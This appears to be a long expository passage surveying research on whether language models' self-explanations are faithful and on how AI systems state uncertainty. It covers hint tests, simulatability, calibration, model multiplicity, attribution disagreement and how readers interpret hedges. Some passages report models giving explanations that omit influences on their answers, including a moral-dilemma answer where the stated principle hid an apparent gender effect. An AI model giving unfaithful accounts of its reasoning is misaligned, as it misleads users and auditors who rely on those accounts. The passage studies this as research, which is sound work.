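If an explanation doesn't mention the hint, a hint test treats the omission as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the omission may only show that the explanation is incomplete. A language model spreads its computation over many parts at once, so a short explanation may be accurate about what it includes and still omit the hint.

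The researchers first reproduced the pessimistic result on three fairly small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. They then tested those failures in other ways. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer in those cases. When they made Llama-3.2-3B forget individual reasoning steps, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step that mattered. Other models did less well on one test or the other.

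They also asked the models for many explanations instead of one. If c out of n sampled explanations mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and sixteen attempts, this chance came close to 90% for one model, gemma-3-4b, and stayed below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models can report the hint but often leave it out for lack of room.

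This is the weakest part of their case. If 13 of 128 explanations mention the hint, the formula gives an 84% chance that at least one of sixteen attempts will mention it, although about nine in ten readers would receive an explanation that doesn't. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that this amounts to picking favourable runs. They reply that extra attempts made little difference with the other two hints, which chance alone would not predict. But extra attempts would also make little difference if models mentioned a hint only once in a thousand attempts.

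Their experiment on cause and effect is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and gave it to the model with the original question, without the hint. If the hinted answer then becomes more probable, the reasoning itself must carry some of the hint's influence. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.20 with the model's original reasoning, written without the hint, and 0.45 with the reasoning written under the hint. The indirect effect, which passes through the text, is 0.25. To find the direct effect, they added the hint to the question and kept the original reasoning. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. The reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers and did not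 only justify them afterwards.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the reader needs to know. Suppose a lender has a language model assess loan applications, and a branch manager's note recommends refusing one of them. The model writes a paragraph about the applicant's debt and then refuses. It would have approved the application without writing the paragraph, so the paragraph helped produce the refusal. But the applicant learns nothing about the note, which they would most want to dispute. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are useful for finding out whether a model reports a known influence, and they do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. They are right that omitting an influence does not make the rest of an explanation false, but the explanation is still inadequate for anyone whose complaint is about that influence.

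Their evidence also has a technical weakness. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Some explanations counted as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of the tests on cases with no hint-related words, and their findings held.

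### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in other cases. If the applicant's letter is right about debt, someone who reads it should be better at predicting how the lender's model will treat a similar applicant who owes less. The ability to make such predictions is called simulatability. Mayne and colleagues have built the most extensive test of it for self-explanations.

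The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same data, differing in at most two details.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the original model will answer the second question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

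The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. It gained 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the score is 9/30, or 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. The gain is divided by the largest possible gain because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time cannot gain more than 10 points. A score of 1 means that explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

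Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including then-leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows the gains for five of the models and the share of their explanations that were highly misleading. Mayne and colleagues use that term when every predictor got the answer wrong after reading the explanation.

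| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.01% | 81.14% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's explanations helped predictors more on average than Gemini 3 Flash's, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's explanations misled every predictor. Someone who receives a single explanation cannot tell from either average whether that explanation is misleading.

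One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on each side it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". A reader who believed this would expect the same choice after the researchers swapped the genders, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The four men died in both versions, which suggests that gender influenced the choice, though two answers are too few to establish it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

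In the income data, changes to education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes to sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and were not generally hiding social bias. Inconsistency was not the main problem either. A model that gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly, but the researchers estimated that Gemma 3 27B's answers were stable enough to allow a gain of 91.0%, far above the 34.9% they measured.

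### Useful summaries and real causes

An explanation might help a predictor just by being sensible, even if it reflects nothing specific to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

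For the GPT-5 family, explanations by outside models produced a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for self-explanations. Across the five families, outside models' explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanations. A more cautious reading is therefore that any capable model can produce most of the gain by seeing the question and the answer and offering a reasonable account of them, and that only the small remainder is evidence of insight into the particular model.

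A summary can also help an observer predict decisions well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose the lender's model relies on postcode, and applicants in certain postcodes tend to have high debts. A letter that gives debt as the reason would still help an observer predict many decisions correctly. Only a pair of applicants who differ in debt but share a postcode, or the reverse, would expose the error, and real data may contain few such pairs. Mayne and colleagues chose real records because invented ones can be unrealistic, but an auditor trying to separate two causes may need to invent some.

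The choice of comparison questions affects the result in other ways. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both language models and people, but how much they helped depended on how the questions were constructed and who made the predictions. Their predictors tended to repeat the model's original answer, and explanations helped them see when it would change. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had the opposite tendency. Without explanations, they wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%.

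The score also depends on the predictor's ability. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five predictors, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, a normalized gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of about 23%. It could already infer more from the original answer, so it had less to learn from the explanations. If this trend continues with future predictors, scores could fall even though the explanations stay the same.

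The choice of baseline can change how models rank. Mayne and colleagues ran a version in which the baseline predictor saw neither the explanation nor the model's original answer. Among the Qwen 3 models, the smallest went from the lowest gain to the highest. That model chose the same option almost every time, so seeing one of its answers helped a predictor a great deal, whatever the explanation said. A normalized gain is easiest to interpret when the questions, predictors and baseline all stay the same.

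### When the tests disagree

If all these tests measured one property, an improvement on one should appear on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* by training three small models to do better on one test and scoring them on the rest. They used six measures and left out hint tests, which they considered too sensitive to how a researcher decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

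Four of the measures alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with meaningless symbols. Training a model on one of these measures raised its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. This suggests the measures have something in common, but the score did not improve in about a third of the comparisons. The measures conflict partly because the answer should stay the same after a paraphrase but change after the other three alterations. A model that changes its answer after any alteration would therefore score well on three of the measures and badly on paraphrasing.

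Training on the test that makes a model forget a reasoning step improved scores on the other measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Sun and colleagues recommend this test as the better training target, though their models had at most eight billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions. Developers can also train models directly on prediction tests, as Hase and Potts (2026) did in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

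Whether larger models appear to explain themselves more faithfully can depend on the test. Wang and colleagues report that faithfulness peaked at around 13 billion parameters when Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, but kept rising with size in other researchers' work. In *Lie to Me*, Young found almost no relationship between size and acknowledging hints. Mayne and colleagues found that prediction gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. These studies also used different models and questions, so the tests may not explain all of the disagreement.

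Readers also have to decide whether to trust the reasoning trace or the explanation that follows it. In Young's experiments, the trace was far more likely than the explanation to mention a hint. But when Mayne and colleagues tested the Qwen 3 models, the explanations were better for predicting other answers. They were also shorter, averaging 135 words against 722 for the traces. These results are compatible, because an explanation can give the main factors clearly and still omit a minor or embarrassing one that appears somewhere in the trace. An auditor who suspects a particular influence would do better to search the trace, while a reader who wants to know what generally drives the model's answers may get more from the explanation.

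Some researchers have tried to settle such disagreements by building an answer key. Sun describes two approaches. Experts can label reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful, or researchers can design tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have carried out. Both let researchers check the tests themselves, but each answer key applies only to its own task. A test that works on an artificial puzzle has not been shown to work on a lender's model, where nobody knows in advance which steps led to 0.58.

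## Which uncertainties an explanation should state

Suppose an auditor tests the refusal letter and finds it faithful. This applicant missed the threshold by only 0.02, but the letter is still worded as firmly as one to an applicant who scored 0.15. Three things about the refusal could be uncertain, and the lender has to check each separately.

| What is uncertain | The applicant's question | How the lender could check |
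|---|---|---|
| The output | Am I really a poor risk? | Compare past scores with past repayments |
| The choice of model | Would an equally good model have approved me? | Train other models and enter the application in each |
| The explanation | Would another method, or a second run, give other reasons? | Repeat the explanation and compare |

A decision can be uncertain in one way and not in another. For example, a hundred models might all give a loan applicant a 0.40 probability of repaying, so the lender would refuse the loan whichever model it used. If that probability is right, 40 in every 100 such applicants would have repaid, so whether this applicant would have repaid is very uncertain.

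### Chance and lack of knowledge

An applicant who scores 0.58 may fail to repay because of an unforeseeable accident or redundancy. Researchers call this chance variation aleatoric uncertainty. The score may also be unreliable because the lender's model learned from few similar applicants. This lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. More training data can usually reduce lack of knowledge but not chance variation, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt.

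The score alone doesn't show which of the two kinds of uncertainty the applicant faces. The lender may have records of 10,000 similar people, 5,800 of whom repaid, or of only 12, seven of whom repaid. Both give a score of about 0.58. With 10,000 records, the lender knows the risk well and has decided not to take it, but with 12 it hardly knows the risk and could reasonably ask for more documents or pass the application to a loan officer.

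The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice. Ulmer and colleagues warn that the available methods are often unreliable, and that more information can sometimes reduce either kind. For example, redundancy counts as chance in a model that uses only debt and income, but a lender that also asked when the applicant's contract ends could predict some redundancies. A lender can still state how many similar cases a score is based on without deciding how much of the uncertainty is due to chance.

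### Whether scores match outcomes

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a calibrated loan model gives each applicant in a group a 0.58 probability of repaying, about 58% of them repay. Similarly, about 90% of the answers that a calibrated chatbot gives with 90% confidence are right.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into bins by confidence and calculate

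ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

The sum runs over the bins. For bin m, nₘ is the number of answers, accuracyₘ is the share of them that are right, and confidenceₘ is their average stated confidence. A score of zero means confidence and accuracy match in every bin. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. A reader who sees only the ECE can't tell that all of the error comes from the answers given with 90% confidence.

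Good calibration on average is also weak evidence that one person's score is accurate. Suppose the lender's model gives 0.58 to 50 salaried and 50 self-employed applicants, and that 40 of the salaried and 18 of the self-employed repay. In total, 58 out of 100 repay, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that score, but the repayment rate is 80% for the salaried and 36% for the self-employed. Cavus notes that overall calibration error often hides such differences. An auditor could find this gap by checking the two groups separately, then split them again by age, trade or town. With enough splits, each group would contain one person, who either repays or does not.

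In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that two language models with similar average calibration can express very different confidence in individual cases. They propose a score for how much the correct answer would surprise readers of a particular statement. Researchers need to know the correct answer to calculate the score, so it can help them evaluate a chatbot on exam questions, but users cannot use it to decide how far to trust a new answer.

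Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% across five commercial language models. They also cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but the results show how large the gap between confidence and accuracy can be in a widely used product.

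### Whether another model would have agreed

Models with similar overall accuracy can give different decisions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, two models can each be right about 800 of 1,000 applicants but wrong about different people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this is not a mistake by the developer. Developers have to choose the training data, the type of model and its settings, and several combinations may work equally well.

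Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate models and enters the application in each, and 42 of them approve it. Frohnapfel and colleagues measure the split with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = min(approvals, refusals) / number of models = 42 / 100 = 0.42.

The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A score of 0.58 also implies a 42% risk that the applicant will not repay, but this is a coincidence, since the ratio is a share of models and the risk is a share of applicants.

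A conflict ratio of 0.30 could mean that 30 of the 100 models would approve the applicant or that 70 would, so a refused applicant also needs to know the number of approvals. The applicant would also benefit from knowing how far apart the scores were. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe two situations that produce a split. If all 100 scores lie between 0.57 and 0.62, the models agree about the risk and the threshold happens to divide them. If the scores range from 0.30 to 0.85, the models disagree about the risk itself, and the lender lacks knowledge about this applicant.

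Cavus measured how often such splits occur in nine public credit datasets. He or she trained up to 20 models on each and kept those within 5% of the best on AUC, a common measure of how well scores rank good cases above bad ones. The models almost never disagreed with the best one when their average confidence was above 90%. Near the study's cut-off of 0.50, between 50% and 80% of them disagreed with it. Disagreement was also higher for people with the rarer outcome, usually default, averaging 13.8% versus 6.2% for everyone else.

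Improving calibration does not reliably reduce disagreement. In five of the datasets, where the models were poorly calibrated, Cavus found that correcting their scores also reduced disagreement. In two small datasets where the models were already well calibrated, the corrections made both calibration and disagreement worse. Cavus suggests that these corrections, based on only 200 to 264 cases, fitted noise. A lender that adjusts its scores to improve their average calibration may therefore reverse some individual decisions for no good reason.

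The result also depends on which models count as equally good. In an experiment on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model whose accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best model's 77.6%. A model with 67.6% accuracy would have qualified, though few applicants would consider it equally good. A lender could choose a stricter tolerance and report less conflict.

A lender can also miss conflict between models by searching too narrowly. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to classify, so the true conflict ratio for those cases was 0.5. They trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and random starting points, and missed much of the conflict. When they trained just 200 models, each on its own random resample of 800 records, they came close to the true ratios. A lender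 that only retrains its model on the same data could therefore report near-agreement in good faith while missing much of the conflict.

### A lower bound on error

Freiesleben and colleagues use the split between models to set a lower bound on the probability of a wrong decision. They call a decision correct if it follows from the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's details. For this lender, it would be correct to approve an applicant whose true probability is at least 0.60 and to refuse anyone else. The bound is

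P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}.

Of the 100 models, 42 approve this applicant and 58 refuse. One of these groups must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 42% chance of being wrong about the applicant.

The bound assumes that the applicant's data are correct, that the lender's model is a random draw from all the models its selection process could have produced, and that the lender has no good reason to think this model is better than the rest. A lender that deliberately picked the most cautious of the 100 models would break the assumption of a random draw. The 42% is an estimate from a sample of models, and Freiesleben and colleagues show that such estimates tend to be slightly too low.

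The probability applies to drawing a model before anyone knows what it will decide, so it doesn't mean that a refusal the applicant has already received has at least a 42% chance of being wrong. Every model that refuses is right if refusal is correct for this applicant, and wrong if approval is correct. The split doesn't show which is true, and if the majority of the 100 models are right, so was the lender. Calculating the probability that this particular refusal is wrong would require a further assumption about how likely it was that approval was correct in the first place.

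"Wrong" is also defined narrowly here, so refusing an applicant whose true probability of repayment is 0.59 counts as correct, even though they would probably have repaid.

The lender could therefore write that 42 of 100 equally accurate models would have approved the application, but not that there is a 42% chance the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to receive this information, partly because it may help them challenge a decision. Frohnapfel and colleagues would give it to the organisation using the model, which could then decide whether the model is reliable enough for that person. If only the lender sees how the models split, the applicant has to trust the lender to act on it.

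### Whether the reasons would change

The reasons a letter gives for a decision can be uncertain even when the decision is not. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan denial. A bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

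The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the exact numbers, because different methods calculate different things. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top three for the loan applicant were debt, time in job and payment record, and another method's were debt, postcode and income, the feature agreement would be 1/3.

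Krishna and colleagues found that six explanation methods often disagreed on four real datasets. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An applicant who receives only one of the explanations has even less to go on, because they cannot see that other methods give conflicting ones.

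But two methods can disagree and both be right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. Debt could matter a great deal in SHAP, which compares an applicant with the average applicant, and very little in LIME, which gives the most weight to near neighbours. A lender can avoid some of the confusion by stating the comparison, for example "compared with our average applicant".

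It is more worrying if a single method ranks the reasons differently when rerun with the same settings. Martens and colleagues pointed out that approximate SHAP calculations can do this. Explanations can also change sharply after a tiny change in the input, even if the prediction stays the same. In the position paper *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) considers this an unavoidable result of approximating a complex model with a simpler one, but the paper's evidence for this is a 2018 study. A sharp change may also be accurate, because a model can reach the same decision about two similar people for different reasons.

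One remedy is to give each reason an error range. Suppose the lender calculates that debt changed the score by −0.10 (range −0.13 to −0.07) and that time in the job changed it by −0.05 (range −0.11 to +0.01). The lender can then write with some confidence that debt lowered the score. It cannot be sure that debt mattered more than time in the job, because the ranges overlap, or even that time in the job lowered the score, because that range includes zero.

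Several methods produce such ranges, but not all would help an applicant. *φ-Table* (2025) treats attributions as estimates that vary with the samples and the fitted model, and lists earlier methods for measuring the variation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for an input's average importance across many people, which would show how much debt matters to the lender's model in general. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives ranges for individual cases, but for whole types of data, such as all images together, rather than single inputs. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) matches the letter most closely, because it calculates ranges for a single prediction to separate robust reasons from fragile ones.

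A range is useful only if the reader knows what it covers. If it comes from running SHAP many times on the lender's model, it reflects error in the calculation, which the lender can reduce with more computing time. If it comes from retraining the model on resampled data, it shows how the reasons would vary between models. More SHAP runs will not narrow that range, and a wide one does not make the explanation of the lender's own model inaccurate. An applicant who wants to know why this lender refused needs the first range, and one who wonders whether the reason was an accident of training needs the second.

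### Explaining why a system is unsure

A percentage tells a reader how much doubt there is but not where it comes from. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that points to the passages behind a language model's doubt. The model receives a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE then works in three steps:

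1. It measures the model's uncertainty as entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is the probability the model gives to each of the three verdicts. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give an entropy of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11.
2. It uses the model's attention weights, which link words in one text to words in another, to find pairs of passages that mattered to the verdict. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
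3. It gives the three most important pairs to the first model, which writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty. In one version, CLUE also steers the model's attention towards those passages as it writes.

Sun and colleagues compared CLUE with a simpler prompt that asked the model to point out conflicting or supporting passages by itself. They used 600 claims from each of two datasets and ran the main comparison on three models. They tested faithfulness with a version of the word-insertion test, which checked whether the explanations mentioned the inserted words that had changed the model's uncertainty most. The score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The simple prompt scored between −0.13 and −0.03, so its explanations tended to mention the wrong words. CLUE with steering did better in every case, scoring between 0.02 and 0.10, but even the best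 score is a weak correlation. The test also relies on the kind of random insertion that Mayne and colleagues criticised.

Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the simple prompt and two from versions of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. These figures appear to count both versions together. Random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, so by this measure the preference for CLUE is small for helpfulness and negligible for overall quality. The participants also agreed with one another moderately at best.

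The idea behind CLUE is therefore more convincing than the tool itself. If an applicant's payslips and tax return showed different incomes, the applicant could learn which document to correct from a letter that pointed out the conflict, but not from "58%". But Sun and colleagues tested CLUE only on fact-checking, and it explains only doubt that comes from conflicting evidence. Missing evidence or gaps in what the model has learned, which CLUE does not cover, may be the larger problem for an unusual applicant. CLUE also requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outsider could not use it on a closed commercial system.

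### Why stated uncertainty is hard to check

Nobody can observe the true probability that a particular applicant will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a lender can only estimate it from other people's records. Whether one applicant with a score of 0.58 repays or defaults does not settle whether the score was correct. Checks on stated uncertainty therefore have to use groups of applicants, which brings in all the problems of averages.

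In the loan case, the lender refuses everyone who scores below 0.60, so it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. It can check its calibration among the people it approved, but not at the applicant's score of 0.58. To check it there, the lender would have to lend to some people below the threshold as an experiment, or use records from a time when the threshold was lower.

A system can also look candid by hedging everything. The chatbot in the earlier example was right 135 times out of 200. If it had stated 67.5% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, better than the 0.075 it scored when it separated its stronger answers from its weaker ones. But a user would not have known which answers to check.

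The Brier score, a stricter measure, only partly solves this. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The original chatbot scores 0.225 and the one that always states 67.5% scores 0.219. A chatbot that correctly stated 75% for the first hundred answers and 60% for the second would do best, at 0.214. Useful distinctions between answers improve the score, but by so little that a developer could easily overlook it.

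Companies also have a reason to hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had sounded confident than if they had hedged. A blanket warning could protect a chatbot's developer in the same way, whether or not it helps users. Users may also read hedges and percentages differently from how the developer meant them. In the five commercial models that Ulmer and colleagues analysed, the relationship between how confident the wording was and whether the answer was correct ranged from perfect to the reverse of what it should be.

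A lender could likewise print "all credit scores involve some uncertainty" on every letter. The sentence is true, but an applicant could not tell from one letter whether it meant anything in their case. An auditor could check by comparing letters to applicants for whom 100 models gave the same result with letters to applicants for whom the results differed. If both groups received the same warning, it is as uninformative as "based on our criteria".

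## Whether readers take in the uncertainty that is stated

Suppose the lender replaces the blanket warning with a sentence about this applicant: "It is possible that another equally good model would have approved your application." The sentence is true, since 42 of the lender's 100 models approved. But Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The average reading would therefore match the lender's figure, but one applicant might think that 17 of the models approved and another that 89 did.

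### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

Internal confidence is the probability that a model's calculations assign to its answer. Expressed confidence is the confidence stated in the model's text, such as "90%" or "I'm fairly sure". Perceived confidence is the confidence a reader infers from that text. The table shows how researchers measure each, using the example of an invented chatbot that gives this kind of answer correctly 60% of the time.

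| Confidence | How researchers measure it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Read off the probability of each possible answer, or repeat the question and count how often the same answer comes back | 0.60 |
| Expressed | Ask the model for a percentage, or convert its wording into a number | "Likely", which the developer defines as 60% |
| Perceived | Ask readers for a number, or record whether they accept the answer | 80% |

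The chatbot's internal and expressed confidence both match its accuracy, so a developer who tested only the chatbot would find nothing wrong. The error arises because readers define "likely" differently from the developer.

Researchers measure different things when they study perceived confidence. They may ask how sure the AI seems, how likely the answer is to be right, or whether the reader would act on it. A reader who doesn't act on an answer may still have understood the stated confidence. Someone can understand that a chatbot is 90% sure and not believe it, or believe it and still look the answer up because a mistake could have serious consequences.

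### Putting doubt into words

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared all three kinds of confidence in seven languages. To find out how people interpret hedges, they had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of certainty and selected 560 (80 per language). Ten native speakers of each language judged how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was to be correct, giving a lowest and a highest chance. The instructions included an example in which "I am quite sure the answer is A" had a range of 60 to 90.

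The researchers turned each set of ranges into a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They chose the α and β that maximise

Σ log[F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ)],

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of person i's range and F(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. The bracket is the share of the curve inside that person's range, so the best curve fits as much of itself as possible into everyone's ranges. If people agree on a narrow range, the curve has a sharp peak, and if they disagree it spreads out. A single number for each hedge would hide that difference.

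Terranova and colleagues then gave 23 versions of openly available models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten runs, then hedges, and finally percentages. When giving percentages, the models favoured multiples of five, and some expressed less than 25% confidence in the answer they had picked from four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

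Asking the models to hedge also made their internal probabilities less well calibrated, so some of the loss occurs before anyone reads the answer. The average expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.11 when the models only had to answer and 0.28 when they also had to hedge.

The ranking depends on the task. When the researchers removed the answer options, the average probability of the words in an answer had an error of 0.54, against 0.49 for hedges, probably because word probability reflects a sentence's fluency more than its truth. The models were also small or medium-sized. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested larger models too and found that neither words nor numbers consistently had the lower error. With GPT-5 mini, percentages had a lower error than hedges on one set of factual questions (0.29 against 0.34)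 and a higher one on another (0.32 against 0.21). Those hedges came from a prompt that told the model to hedge when unsure. Without that prompt, the errors for hedges rose to 0.48 and 0.25.

Some stated confidence is uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

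### Differences between languages

The ranges people gave for the 560 answers differed between languages. The average range was 47% to 69% in Italian, 39% to 61% in English and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher values than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers lower values. For about 11% of the answers, people's ranges fell into groups that did not overlap. In Japanese the share was 25%. One such answer translates as "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now", which some people put near zero and others at a low to moderate chance.

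GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so the differences may come partly from its wording rather than from the readers. Terranova and colleagues also excluded anyone who gave a highly certain answer a minimum below 40% or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. This removes careless participants, but also people who actually read the phrases that way. Three of the ten Hindi speakers dropped out.

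In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested bilinguals in both of their languages to avoid comparing different groups of people. They recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o's confidently worded answers to exam questions were wrong.

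| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on confident wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| How often GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| The two multiplied ("overreliance risk") | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

The product is a rough estimate of how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o words its answers confidently. The two rates come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, but participants never saw an answer they could have found implausible.

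The comparison of reliance rates is firmer evidence. The same people relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English when the reply contained any expression of certainty or doubt, including a hedge. GPT-4o followed Japanese custom, and 59% of its expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. This hedging may not protect Japanese readers from relying too much on the AI, because readers have good reason to discount hedges where hedging is ordinary politeness.

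### Longer explanations sound surer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers. Their 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal probability.

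When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

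Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the range of the models' internal confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate these models' accuracy even after reading every explanation correctly. This objection is weaker against the second result, because a person who expects too much of every answer can still rank the answers by how likely they are to be right.

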